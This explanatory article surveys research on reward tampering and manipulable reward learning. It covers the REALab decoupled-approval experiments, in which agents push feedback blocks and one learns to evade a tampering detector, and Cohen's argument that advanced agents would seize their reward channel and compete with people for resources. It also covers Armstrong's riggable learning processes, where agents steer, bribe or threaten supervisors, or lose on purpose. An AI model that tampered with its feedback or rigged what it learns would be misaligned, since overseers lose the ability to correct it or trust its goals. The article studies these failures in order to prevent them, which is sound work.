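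Another reader disliked the reliance on misperception, since a programmer could easily leave an automated system in the hall that gives the wrong signal, and the robot has no built-in way to tell a person from a faulty machine. The reader added that the supervisor might also act against her own preferences. Everitt agreed that the same model could describe someone under the influence of drugs or propaganda, but preferred an error that didn't require an irrational person. Misperception is still plausible, because inputs can be constructed to make neural networks misidentify what is in front of them.

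A robot could refuse to trust a reading until several sources agreed. Everitt thought that this might help somewhat, but that a cluster of corrupt states could all support the same false conclusion.

The example is more contrived than a short circuit in the shower, and the paper acknowledges that value learners may be less vulnerable than reinforcement learners. The two also respond differently to correction. A reinforcement learner that finds out its sensor is broken in the shower has no reason to leave, but the value learner would leave the hall if it found out that its view of the supervisor was false, because it wants what she wants.

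### Why designers must specify the likelihood

To discount false evidence, a direct learner needs a likelihood that covers it. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues write the likelihood as

$$P(D_{t+1} \mid \Theta_*, S_t, A_t),$$

the probability of receiving the data $D_{t+1}$ if the intended reward function is $\Theta_*$, the world is in state $S_t$ and the agent takes action $A_t$.

The designers have to specify the likelihood, because the agent never observes $\Theta_*$. Experience shows the agent how often each answer follows each action, but only for the true value of $\Theta_*$. The likelihood must also describe how the user would have answered if she had wanted something else.

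The robot that asks a leading question about paperclips and pencils shows what a mistake can cost. Suppose it starts out undecided, and its likelihood assumes that the user names her true preference nine times in ten. It asks ten leading questions and hears "paperclips" ten times. By its own likelihood, the odds in favour of paperclips are now

$$\left(\frac{0.9}{0.1}\right)^{10} \approx 3.5 \text{ billion to one.}$$

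With a correct likelihood, "paperclips" would be almost certain whatever she wanted, and the odds would stay close to even.

A model of people as roughly rational allows for their ordinary mistakes but not for tampering. To cover tampering, the designers would have to describe how the data depend on $\Theta_*$ after everything the agent might do, including kinds of interference that nobody has thought of yet.

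### Judging a state from somewhere else

Designers can also change where the evidence comes from. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues define decoupled feedback as a setup in which an agent in state $s$ receives a report $\hat R_s(s')$ about the reward of a randomly chosen state $s'$, or a blank if that reward isn't observable from $s$. For example, a robot in the kitchen could ask someone there whether it should be standing in the shower.

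Their smallest example has two states with a true reward of 0 or 1 each, and the agent knows that at most one state is corrupt:

| Type of feedback | Reports in state 1 | Reports in state 2 | True rewards still possible (state 1, state 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | State 1 is worth 0 | State 2 is worth 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |
| Decoupled | State 1 is worth 0, state 2 is worth 1 | State 1 is worth 0, state 2 is worth 1 | (0, 1) |

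With decoupled feedback, any other pair of true rewards would mean that both states were giving false reports.

More generally, suppose at most $q$ states are corrupt and the agent can always get from any state to any other. The paper proves that the agent can learn the true reward function in finite expected time if it can observe each state's reward either from a safe state or from more than $2q$ different states. If at most two states are corrupt, for example, observing from five states is enough, because at least three of the reports are true and the agent can go by the majority. The average regret of an agent that uses observed rewards as evidence then falls to zero.

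Ordinary reinforcement learning meets this condition only if nothing is corrupt. A robot that watches a supervisor does somewhat better, but her actions mostly give it evidence about states a few steps away. Stories and careful human evaluations that the agent receives in the lab can both describe almost any state, so Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues consider them the safest of the sources they compare.

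The majority of reports is reliable only when errors depend on where the agent is, as they do with a faulty sensor. If a supervisor wrongly believes that showers are good for robots, she will say so in every room, and the majority will be wrong.

### The decoupled-approval experiments

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to actions. A supervisor gives an action $a$ in state $s$ an approval score $\delta(s,a)$ that already takes its long-term consequences into account. The agent can therefore be myopic, meaning that it maximizes only the current step's approval.

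Making an agent myopic doesn't remove its incentive to tamper. Suppose work earns an approval of 1, and pressing a button earns 0 but adds 10 to the next score shown. If the agent gets feedback on each action after taking it, it sees 1 for work and 10 for the button, so it learns to press the button.

A decoupled agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one, asks about the other (the query), and learns only from the answer. If it presses the button half the time, the button adds an average of 5 to every answer. Answers about work then average 6 and answers about the button average 5, so work still scores 1 higher.

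The proof for policy-gradient learning, which adjusts a policy $\pi$ towards actions with better feedback, generalises this. Let $k$ be the query and $c_{s'}$ the amount that corruption adds in the next state. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\delta(s,k) + c_{s'})\, \nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\delta(s,k)\, \nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)\right].$$

Because $k$ and the executed action are independent, the corruption multiplies a term that averages to zero. On average, the agent learns just as it would from uncorrupted approval.

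Uesato and colleagues tested this in REALab, a simulated three-dimensional world that encodes feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can change by pushing or throwing a block. The task is to collect small apples worth 1 each, then stand on a sensor that unlocks a door and take a large apple worth 10, which ends the episode. A network already trained on true rewards served as the supervisor and did not specifically penalise tampering. An episode counted as tampering if the true and observed feedback ever differed by more than 10.

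| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learner | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard learner with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Q-learning from approval | 26% | 9.5 |
| Q-learning from decoupled approval | 12% | 11.9 |
| Policy gradient from approval | 18% | 13.4 |
| Policy gradient from decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Learner with direct access to true rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

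The learner with direct access to true rewards has nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% is probably accidental. The decoupled policy-gradient agent matches that rate. Much of the improvement over the standard learner came from myopic approval, which reduced tampering to 26% and 18% before decoupling reduced it further. The agents without decoupling tampered when they came across a block on their way to the apples, but didn't go looking for one. The results are averages over only two training runs, but the approval agents' tampering rates varied by less than three percentage points between runs.

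The decoupled Q-learning agent also needed a correction because it updated its estimates of some actions more often than others. Without the correction, it tampered in 19% of episodes despite receiving the same feedback. An agent's incentives therefore depend on the details of its learning algorithm as well as its feedback.

The tampering detector was a neural network trained on examples of tampering. It subtracted reward for suspicious behaviour and could end the episode. It caught every episode of tampering by a standard learner that had trained without it. An agent trained against the detector eventually learned to spin between the two blocks and move each a little at a time. In 46% of episodes, this agent tampered without the detector ending the episode.

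Uesato and colleagues assume that tampering raises the scores of all queries equally, which they consider too strong an assumption for many real situations. The guarantee fails if an action raises approval mainly for itself, as when an assistant's sales pitch persuades the user that sales pitches are helpful. A human supervisor would also find it harder to judge an action the agent didn't take than one whose results she could see.

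In 2021, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues wrote that many methods for learning a reward function relied on feedback about hypothetical cases. In 2022 the AI researcher Michael Cohen objected that approval limits what an agent can achieve, because people can't predict the results of an advanced agent's most inventive plans. The agent therefore learns to do whatever a person would find most promising, and designers could get much the same behaviour by training a system to imitate someone who thinks carefully before acting. Uesato and colleagues had hoped that AI systems could help the supervisor judge.

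### The message and what it is about

Decoupling protects a message from interference, but the agent must still work out what the message refers to. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that an advanced agent may come to value the message itself.

The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* illustrates the argument with a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera shows the number to an agent, which receives it as a reward. The agent's past rewards have always matched both the number on the box and the number in front of the camera. To find out which one matters, the agent can put a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Its reward then matches the paper, so the agent concentrates on the camera from then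 on. No observation could have refuted the camera hypothesis, because every reward reaches the agent through the camera.

The first of the argument's six premises is that a sufficiently advanced agent is at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about its environment, and so will think of the camera. Critics object that reward may shape an agent in training without becoming its aim. Cohen replies that an agent facing one unfamiliar video game after another can do well only by treating the score as evidence of what counts as success and then pursuing it. One critic compares the agent to a monk who knows that narcotics would feel better than meditation but still refuses them. This example is consistent with the premise, because the monk has formed the hypothesis, but he doesn't choose his actions by how rewarding they will be. Cohen and colleagues analyse an idealised agent that does,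 which doesn't settle whether training produces such agents.

The next three premises are that the agent weighs the costs and benefits of learning rationally, that it has no strong initial bias against the camera hypothesis, and that the test is cheap. Suppose that improving the world earns 0.5 per step, that a "1" held in front of the camera would earn 1 per step if the camera hypothesis is true, and that the test costs at most 1. If the agent gives that hypothesis probability $p$ and has $N$ steps left, the test is worthwhile when

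$$0.5\,pN > 1, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{2}{N}.$$

The agent needs to assign the hypothesis a probability of at least 1 in 500,000 when a million steps are left, and at least 20% when ten are left.

Each of these premises has exceptions. A very pessimistic agent might never run the test. An agent that its designers keep close to human behaviour might not run it either, since people rarely hold paper in front of cameras. An agent that has only seen chessboards could be strongly biased towards the hypothesis that reward comes from winning, because it is much simpler than a hypothesis about a computer that records wins. Cohen accepts this example but expects the bias to be weaker in agents that work in the wider world. A myopic agent gains too little from the test to run it.

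If an agent knows it will never see another reward, it can't run the test. Cohen suggests it would then maximise the average of the two hypotheses. A capable agent could do well under both by protecting a "1" in front of the camera while making the world better.

The last two premises explain why valuing the message would be dangerous. One is that if people can't find a theoretical argument that something is impossible, an agent with enough available actions can probably do it. Cohen allows that designers might have such an argument if they sealed the agent and its operator in a room together for the whole task. The other is that a sufficiently advanced agent would beat people who tried to stop it. This is close to true by definition, so it doesn't predict when such an agent might exist. The Conversation adds that more energy can always make the camera a little safer, so the agent would compete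 with people for all the energy there is.

The paper test is less decisive for a value learner. A reinforcement learner maximizes reward and can learn from the test how to get more of it. A value learner could instead infer that the paper had blocked its view of the box, if its designers gave it a likelihood function that allows for blocked views.

Cohen doubts that richer evidence would solve the problem, because demonstrations and judgements of hypothetical plans are messages too. Suppose a supervisor judges an untried plan from a list of the agent's actions and expected observations. The plan might secretly start another program that keeps those observations looking normal. She couldn't tell and would give it a high score, so the agent would learn to make plans that look good to her.

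## When learning becomes a choice of what to learn

An agent that makes bad plans look good to its supervisor exploits the gap between her answers and what she wants. Some learning rules leave no such gap because they define the right goal as whatever she answers, so an agent that can affect her answer can choose its own goal.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes an algorithm that runs a web forum and earns reward for letting users into the private sections if they have the right to enter. It checks this by asking for a password. While it can send only that request, it learns something about each user. But if its designers let it send any message, its best policy is to tell every user the password and then let them all in.

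The bot's rule defines the right to enter as knowing the password, so when the bot tells people the password, it gives them that right and changes the fact it was supposed to find out. The forum's owners would say that the bot had corrupted the test, since they wanted to admit only people they had authorised.

### Motivated value selection

An agent can use its present values to influence the values it will have later. Armstrong named this problem motivated value selection in 2015. An agent that learns by asking questions can do this in many ways, such as choosing whom to ask, waiting until they are tired, or wording the question ambiguously. If it generalises from simple cases, it can also pick the case that gets the reaction it wants. For example, people tend to react differently to diverting a train onto someone than to pushing someone in front of a train, although the two cases are formally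 similar. In extreme cases, the agent could threaten people, or take over the communication channel and send itself the answers.

This can happen even to an agent that scores each future with the values it would have by then, as Dewey's value learner does. Suppose it faces Armstrong's choice between baking one cake and causing three deaths. It gives equal weight to cakes and deaths, but has worked out from earlier observations that its programmer will answer "cake". If it asks, it will bake one cake and score 1. If it doesn't, its values will stay evenly split and it will cause three deaths and score 1.5, so it doesn't ask. If the choice were instead between three cakes and one death, asking would score 3 and not asking 1.5, so the agent would give up almost 1.5 units of score to get someone to say "cake".

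This agent knows what it would hear, but that knowledge hasn't changed its values. A consistent reasoner can't be in this position about an ordinary fact. Someone who trusts a measles test and is sure that it will come back positive should already believe that she has measles. More generally, her present probability should equal the average of the probabilities she expects to have after the test, a rule known as conservation of expected evidence. Armstrong proposes the same rule for values and calls it conservation of expected ethics. If $C(u)$ means that $u$ is the correct utility function, then for every action $a$,

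$$\mathbb{E}\left[P(C(u) \mid a)\right] = P(C(u)).$$

The agent can still learn a lot under this rule. Asking may move its probability for "cake" from 0.5 to 0 or 1, as long as it considers the two results equally likely beforehand.

The rule has a loophole, which involves statements that mix facts and values. Suppose the agent can make three of one thing and one of the other, and will find out which is easy before it acts. With evenly split values it makes the easy one and scores 1.5. If a reliable source tells it that the hard option is the moral one, it will make one of those and score 1, so it avoids the source. Yet the source doesn't favour cakes or deaths overall, and the agent's probability for each stays at 0.5. Armstrong therefore strengthens the rule to hold given any fact $h$:

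$$\mathbb{E}\left[P(C(u) \mid h, a)\right] = P(C(u) \mid h).$$

An agent that satisfies this stronger rule gains nothing by avoiding the source, because it already believes what the source would tell it. Armstrong did not know how to build such an agent, and thought the rule might be too strict unless it covered only some facts. Giving the agent an extra desire to learn its values would break the rule again. For instance, it might avoid a person whose disagreement would make it less sure of what it had learned.

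### Defining a learning process

The 2020 paper puts the problem in a more general form. An agent takes $n$ actions and receives $n$ observations, which together make up a complete history $h_n$. A reward function $R$ gives each complete history a score. A learning process, written $\rho$, is any rule that assigns probabilities to reward functions once the history is complete:

$$P(R \mid h_n, \rho).$$

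This definition is deliberately broad enough to cover both a careful study of human behaviour and an agent that writes a goal on the ground and then reads it back.

The agent has a prior $\xi$ over the environments it might be in. It chooses its policy $\pi$ by Dewey's formula, using $\rho$ for the probabilities of the reward functions. Whether it can steer its own learning therefore depends on $\rho$ and $\xi$.

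Armstrong and colleagues call a process uninfluenceable if it only reveals facts about the environment. Formally, there must be a rule $\eta$ that assigns probabilities to reward functions in each environment $\mu$, such that

$$P(R \mid h_n, \rho) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h_n, \xi).$$

The history then matters only as evidence about which environment the agent is in. *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020) points out that the agent can treat the intended reward function as part of the environment, so direct learning fits this definition.

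The other property concerns averages. Reward functions can be averaged like numbers: half of one plus half of another gives each history the midpoint of its two scores. Write $e_\rho(h_n)$ for the average of all the candidate functions, weighted by their probabilities after the history $h_n$. A process is unriggable if, starting from any partial history $h_m$, the expected result

$$\sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid h_m, \pi, \xi)\, e_\rho(h_n)$$

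is the same for every policy. Otherwise it is riggable.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because substituting the first definition into this sum gives an average over environments, weighted by $P(\mu \mid h_m, \xi)$, in which the policy no longer appears.

### Banker or doctor

The paper's main example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. The first answer settles the question. The banker reward function, $R_B$, is easy to satisfy and gives a reward of 10 whichever parent the child asks. The doctor reward function, $R_D$, gives 1.

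The child always learns the same way, by accepting the answer. Whether the child can manipulate this process depends on what the child believes about the parents.

| The child's prior | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Expected reward (mother, father) | Type of process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | 5.5, 5.5 | Uninfluenceable |
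| All four pairs of answers are equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | 5.5, 5.5 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | 10, 1 | Riggable |

Under the first prior, there are two possible worlds. The rule $\eta$ assigns $R_B$ to the world where both parents would say "banker" and $R_D$ to the other. The child can find out which world it is in by asking either parent.

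The second prior gives the same chances, but no suitable $\eta$ exists. Consider the world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". A child who asks the mother and hears "banker" becomes certain of $R_B$ and still considers this world possible, so $\eta$ would have to assign $R_B$ to it. But a child who asks the father and hears "doctor" becomes certain of $R_D$, so $\eta$ would also have to assign $R_D$ to the same world, and it can't assign both.

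Under the third prior, the child picks a career by choosing which parent to ask. Asking the mother leads to a reward of 10 and asking the father leads to a reward of 1, so the child asks the mother.

In general, let $p$ be the probability that only the mother would say "banker", and $q$ the probability that only the father would. Asking the mother instead of the father raises the chance of hearing "banker" by $p - q$ and the expected reward by $9(p-q)$. The process is unriggable when $p = q$, and uninfluenceable only when both are zero.

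$p$ and $q$ can easily become unequal. Suppose a child with the second prior finds the mother's diary, which shows that she would say "banker". Then $p$ rises to 1/2, $q$ falls to 0, and asking the mother is worth 4.5 more than asking the father. Under the first prior, the same diary would reveal both parents' answers, and the child would still have no reason to ask one parent rather than the other.

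### The martingale property

If a process is unriggable, the agent has a definite expected reward function at every stage of its history, and for every action $a$ it satisfies

$$e_\rho(h_m) = \sum_o P(o \mid h_m a, \xi)\, e_\rho(h_m a o).$$

Mathematicians call such a quantity a martingale. Its expected next value equals its present value, like a gambler's money in a fair game.

Under the second prior, the child starts with $\tfrac{1}{2}R_B + \tfrac{1}{2}R_D$. Either parent's answer moves this to $R_B$ or $R_D$ with equal probability, so the average doesn't change. Under the third prior, asking the mother always leads to $R_B$ and asking the father always leads to $R_D$. No starting function equals both, so no martingale exists.

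A learning rule can look like ordinary Bayesian updating and still fail this test. *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* gives the example of an agent that begins with even odds on "cake" and "death", then updates on what the programmer says. If the agent can trick or bribe the programmer, it can rig the result.

### Losing at chess on purpose

A fair average doesn't rule out manipulation. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent about to play chess, whose side and goal depend on a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, the agent plays White and gets 1 if White wins. If it lands tails, the agent plays Black and gets 1 if White doesn't win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two goals without affecting which side it will play.

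The agent is equally likely to end up with either goal whether or not it swaps them, so the process is unriggable. But after a swap, the agent is rewarded for losing. Ignoring draws, trying to win against an equal opponent yields an expected reward of about 0.5, while trying to lose against someone who is trying to win yields nearly 1. The agent therefore swaps the goals and loses on purpose.

The swap keeps the chance of each goal the same but changes which goal goes with which side of the coin. Given that the coin lands heads, the probability that the agent should want White to win falls from 1 to 0. Armstrong's stronger 2015 rule would forbid the swap, because the rule has to hold given any fact, including how the coin lands.

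Ryan Carey suggested an analogy with medical trials in a comment on Armstrong's comparison of the formal models. An unriggable process is like a treatment with no average effect, which may still help some patients and harm others, while an uninfluenceable process is like a treatment with no effect on anyone. In the chess example, the swap has no average effect on the goal, yet it reverses the goal in every game.

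This kind of influence could also harm a robot's owner in ways that matter more than a game. Suppose she will be home in an hour and is equally likely to want cooking or tidying. The robot can't choose a setting on its goal switch, but it can spin the switch at random, and its learning rule accepts the first setting. If it spins the switch now rather than waiting for her, both goals remain equally likely and it gains an hour of work, but half the time it will be doing the job she didn't want.

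### Giving up reward under every candidate function

An agent with a riggable learning process may choose an action that every candidate reward function rates as worse. Armstrong and colleagues show this by taking the third prior and making both reward functions subtract 1 if the child asks the mother.

| Choice | Score under $R_B$ | Score under $R_D$ | Function the child ends up with | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
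| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | $R_B$ | 9 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | $R_D$ | 1 |

Under both functions, asking the father scores 1 point more than asking the mother. The child asks the mother anyway, because this leads to a reward of 9 instead of 1, and would do so as long as the penalty for asking her were below 9.

A reader of *Why we want unbiased learning processes* offered a more concrete example. The designers ensure every reward function scores asking permission above acting without it. If the agent gives someone heroin without asking, it sees her ecstasy and learns a function that scores giving her heroin without asking at 5 and asking first at 7. If it asks, she says no, and it learns a function that scores giving her heroin at −1 and asking at 1. Asking scores higher under both functions, but the agent gives her the heroin without asking because it then gets 5, whereas asking would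 get it 1.

The reader wondered whether the agent could choose each action using its current estimate of the reward function and update the estimate only afterwards. That estimate would still depend on the agent's earlier actions. And if the agent planned several steps ahead using its current values, it would again cause three deaths to avoid a question.

A riggable agent can even do a task first and then set its goal to one that rewards it. Suppose a robot is evenly split between a cooking reward function and a washing one, and has just cooked two pizzas. The pizzas are worth 1 under the cooking function and 0 under the washing function, so if the robot stops now it scores 0.5. A lever three steps away would set its goal to cooking, and each step costs 0.05 under both functions. If it walks over and pulls the lever, it scores 0.85. The gain comes entirely from changing which function scores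 the pizzas, since neither function rewards the walk itself.

Armstrong and colleagues define the fault exactly. One policy sacrifices reward with certainty to another if, from some point in the history, every candidate function scores all of the first policy's possible outcomes lower than all of the second's. The definition requires certainty because a sensible learner may choose something that looks worse on average under every candidate. Suppose that doing nothing scores 0 under two functions, each equally likely to be right. The agent could instead find out which is right, raise its score to 1 and lower the other's to −2. This plan scores −0.5 on average under each function, but the agent should still choose it because only the wrong function's score ever falls.

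The paper proves that the best policy for an unriggable process never sacrifices reward with certainty. Suppose one policy is certain to beat another under every candidate function. For each function, we can pick a threshold between the two policies' scores. In the parent example with the penalty, the thresholds could be 9.5 for $R_B$ and 0.5 for $R_D$. The better policy always scores above the threshold for whichever function the agent learns, and the worse policy always scores below it. If the process is unriggable, the expected threshold is the same under both policies, so the better policy also has the higher expected reward. This doesn't hold for the child's riggable process, because the expected threshold depends on which parent the child asks. Asking the mother scores below its threshold but can still earn more reward, because that threshold is much higher than the one for asking the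 father.

A theorem in the other direction uses relabelling. A relabelling replaces each candidate function with another, preserving weighted averages and leaving the link between histories and labels unchanged. By the theorem, a process is riggable if and only if some relabelling makes its best policy sacrifice reward with certainty.

The proof starts from a point where two actions lead to different expected reward functions, such as the choice of parent under the third prior. We can replace $R_B$ with a function that gives 1 for asking the mother and 2 for asking the father, and $R_D$ with one that gives −1 and 0. Both new functions give 1 point more for asking the father. But asking the mother leads to the first function and a reward of 1, whereas asking the father leads to the second and a reward of 0, so the child asks the mother.

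A riggable process doesn't always lead to such a loss with its actual reward functions. In the original example, without the penalty, the child chooses a career but sacrifices nothing, since each function gives the same score for asking either parent. The theorem means that to rule out a sacrifice in a riggable process, designers have to check the reward functions as well as how the process learns.

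### From unriggable to uninfluenceable

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and the paper proves a partial converse. For any unriggable process $\rho$, there is an uninfluenceable process $\rho'$, perhaps with a different set of environments, that predicts the same observations after every action and gives the same expected reward function after every complete history. An agent therefore has the same optimal behaviour under both.

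For the child with the second prior, the paper's construction keeps the four worlds and assigns a reward function to each:

| World | Assigned reward function | Score in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Both parents would say "banker" | $\tfrac{3}{2}R_B - \tfrac{1}{2}R_D$ | 14.5 |
| The parents would disagree, either way round | $\tfrac{1}{2}R_B + \tfrac{1}{2}R_D$ | 5.5 |
| Both parents would say "doctor" | $\tfrac{3}{2}R_D - \tfrac{1}{2}R_B$ | −3.5 |

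If the child hears "banker" from either parent, two worlds remain, and they are equally likely. In one, both parents would say "banker", and in the other they would disagree. The expected reward function is therefore

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{3}{2}R_B - \tfrac{1}{2}R_D\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}R_B + \tfrac{1}{2}R_D\right) = R_B.$$

The scores agree, since 14.5 and 5.5 average 10. After "doctor", the same calculation gives $R_D$, and 5.5 and −3.5 average 1. The function now depends only on the world, and the child behaves as before. A construction like this is always possible because there are usually many more deterministic environments than histories, which leaves plenty of freedom in assigning functions to the environments.

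The weights add to 1, but they aren't probabilities, because one is negative. Neither parent recommended $\tfrac{3}{2}R_B - \tfrac{1}{2}R_D$, which rewards the child for doing badly as a doctor. The same weights appear when Armstrong and colleagues use algebra to make a riggable process unriggable. In their example, one action guarantees the reward function $R$, and another leads to either $R$ or $R'$, depending on a random observation. To keep the average at $R$, the corrected process assigns $\tfrac{3}{2}R - \tfrac{1}{2}R'$ after the first observation and $\tfrac{1}{2}R + \tfrac{1}{2}R'$ after the second. After the first observation, the agent gains by lowering $R'$, which neither original function would reward.

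The converse also doesn't show that the agent's choice makes no difference. Each parent's chance of giving each answer is the same under the first two priors, so a child who may ask only once can't tell the priors apart and behaves the same way under both. But under the second prior, the parents disagree half the time, and when they do, the child's choice of which parent to ask determines the career.

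The theorem also doesn't improve the agent's behaviour. *Learning and manipulating learning* warns that the larger set of environments may need to include impossible ones. In the chess example, the construction needs impossible worlds where the coin would land one way if the agent swapped its goals and the other way if it didn't. In worlds where the agent doesn't affect the coin, the construction assigns an even mixture of the two goals, which is worth 1/2 whoever wins. Although an agent with this process is formally learning a fact it can't influence, it still swaps its goals and loses on purpose.

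### Learning the wrong fact

Even without impossible worlds, an uninfluenceable process can learn the wrong thing. *Learning and manipulating learning* illustrates this with the puzzle of two guards, one of whom always lies. An AI wants to know whether people prefer cake or death. If it immediately asks a guard at random and believes the answer, the process is uninfluenceable, because the answer depends on facts that the AI didn't choose. But if that guard is the liar, the AI learns the wrong preference.

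The AI can rig the method that seems wiser, which is to find out which guard is honest and believe only him. Suppose the AI must accept the honest guard's answer only once it is certain which guard is honest, and it is already nearly sure that the red guard is honest and will say "cake". If death is easier to produce, the AI can avoid becoming certain, or force the red guard to say "death" before becoming certain.

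A reader objected that uninfluenceability doesn't protect the teacher either. Suppose a process always assigns probability 1 to a reward function that counts the teacher's smiles. The agent can't change which function it has, so the process is uninfluenceable, but the agent has a strong incentive to drug the teacher.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued that designers needn't worry about rigging in assistance games. These games assume a true reward function that the agent can't change, so an optimal policy can't rig the learning process relative to the game's prior. Armstrong accepted that an agent can't rig a process of learning about things truly beyond its influence, but replied that it still needs assumptions that connect behaviour to preferences. For example, someone who keeps returning to a restaurant for its Sichuan hot pot and recommends it to friends probably likes it, but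 her visits are much weaker evidence if she owes money to the mobster who owns the place. Shah agreed that a bad prior or update rule could cause serious harm, but said this would be a different failure from rigging.

The two failures can look the same from outside. A patient may want an operation only if she consents to it. An AI that serves this preference will try to persuade her to consent, and so will an AI that is rigging its instructions. Armstrong and colleagues show formally that any learning process can be rewritten as a single ordinary reward function that produces the same behaviour, and nobody can tell from that function whether the process was riggable. Detecting rigging therefore requires an account of what the agent was supposed to be learning about. Whether a person's values are a fact that exists before the agent acts is a separate question.

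Designers also have a practical reason to accept some rigging. According to Armstrong and colleagues, a learning process that people can modify while the agent runs will almost certainly be riggable, because the agent can affect those people. To avoid this, designers would have to settle a lot in advance, including exactly what counts as "asking" and as a "parent". Armstrong and colleagues leave open whether some compromise could be almost unriggable and still easy to correct. Their remedy, which they test in a small gridworld, is to have the agent learn what the answer would have been under a fixed default policy.

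## Learning what the input would have been without the agent

An agent can rig an answer only if its actions affect what people say. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate their remedy with an envelope that contains a reward function. If a designer tells a new agent to maximise the function that someone put in the envelope an hour ago, the agent can learn what it is but not change it. If the designer instead tells the agent to maximise the function that will be in the envelope in an hour, the agent can write its own and put it there.

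The remedy is a third instruction, which tells the agent to maximise the function that would have been in the envelope in an hour's time if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still write a message and put it in the envelope, but it learns nothing from this about what would otherwise have been there. The designers also don't have to settle the goal before they start the agent. Everitt and Hutter compare the idea to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 suggestion of putting an AI's goal in a hidden envelope, so that the AI would have to work out what was inside.

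### Adding a default policy

The construction works for any learning process $\rho$. The designers choose a default policy $\pi$, such as doing nothing, and define

$$P(R \mid \eta_\pi, \mu) = \sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid \pi, \mu)\, P(R \mid h_n, \rho).$$

For each environment $\mu$, the formula applies the original learning process to every complete history $h_n$ that the default policy could produce there and averages the results, weighting each by the probability of its history. This assigns probabilities to reward functions in each environment. The agent's real actions don't appear in the formula.

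Substituting $\eta_\pi$ for $\eta$ in the definition of an uninfluenceable process gives a new learning process, in which the agent's real history is only evidence about which environment it is in. Suppose the forum bot's default policy is only to ask for the password. A user then has the right to enter if she would have replied with the password. The bot can still tell her the password, but doing so no longer gives her the right to enter, so the bot gains nothing by it.

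The answers an agent actually receives still matter as evidence of what it would have heard under its default policy. Suppose a child's default policy is to ask the mother which of two careers to pursue, and all four pairs of answers from the two parents are equally likely. If the child asks the father instead and hears "doctor", the mother is still equally likely to name either career, so the child remains undecided. But if the child knows that the parents agree, the father's answer reveals the mother's, so asking him is enough.

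### Two copies of the world

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues apply the same idea to an implemented reward function that a user can edit. Let $\tilde\Theta_t$ be the rule that would have been in force at step $t$ if a fixed policy, $\pi^{\text{safe}}$, had chosen every action. The agent maximises the expected value of

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \tilde\Theta_t),$$

which scores the states that really occur by the rule that would have existed.

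The causal influence diagram for this agent is a twin network, which contains two copies of most variables. In one copy the agent chooses the actions, and in the other $\pi^{\text{safe}}$ does. Each reward has arrows from the real state and the hypothetical rule. No path leads from the agent's actions to the hypothetical rule, so the agent can't change it. The real rule, $\Theta_t$, can affect the rewards only by giving the agent information that it uses in later decisions.

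If the rule is private, uninformative about how the world changes, and state-based, as Claim 2 also assumes, then the only instrumental goal the agent may have for the implemented reward function is to make it more informative about the hypothetical reward function (Claim 5).

On the rocks-and-diamonds board, suppose $\pi^{\text{safe}}$ goes to the user's tile and stays there. Suppose also that the agent has already learned, by exploring, how the user edits the rule. It predicts that the rule would have rewarded diamonds under $\pi^{\text{safe}}$, so it gathers diamonds. Stepping on a parameter tile would change the real rule but not the one used to score the agent.

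Unlike direct learning, this design does not require designers to specify how people's answers depend on a hidden value. The agent has to predict only what the user would do to the rule, and it can learn that by watching her, provided she behaves the same way in both copies of the world. Everitt and Hutter also point out that the objective stays the same from step to step. An agent that foresees its own later behaviour therefore has no reason to block its learning, unlike a TI-considering agent. Under Claim 5, the agent may still want information, so it might interrogate the user, as a direct learner might.

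### The parents in a gridworld

Armstrong and colleagues tested the construction on a four-by-three board. The agent starts with its father one square to the west and its mother two squares to the east. Money is just north of the agent and a stethoscope is just south. Taking the money earns 10 under the banker function, $R_B$, and taking the stethoscope earns 1 under the doctor function, $R_D$. Taking either one ends the episode, and each turn subtracts 0.1 from the reward under both functions.

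A standard agent gives the two reward functions equal probability until it visits a parent, then adopts the one that first parent names. The counterfactual agent's default policy is to move east three times, which takes it to the mother and then into a wall. Its correct reward function is therefore the one the mother would name.

The experimenters trained both agents with Q-learning, in 1,000 runs for each set-up. The table shows the best policy for each agent and that policy's reward. "True" reward means reward under the function the mother would name.

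| What the parents would say | Standard agent | Reward by its own measure | True reward | Counterfactual agent | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | Takes the money at once | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | Takes the stethoscope | 0.9 |
| All four pairs equally likely | Asks the father and does as he says | 5.2 | 2.45 | Asks the mother and does as she says | 5.0 |
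| The same answer, equally likely to be either | Asks the father and does as he says | 5.2 | 5.2 | Asks the father and does as he says | 5.2 |

In the first case, the standard agent asks its mother a pointless question. It can predict that she will say "banker", but its learning rule counts only answers it has received. If it went straight for the money, it would still be evenly split between the two reward functions and would score 4.9. It therefore spends four extra turns on the trip to ask her, although going straight north would score 0.4 more under both reward functions.

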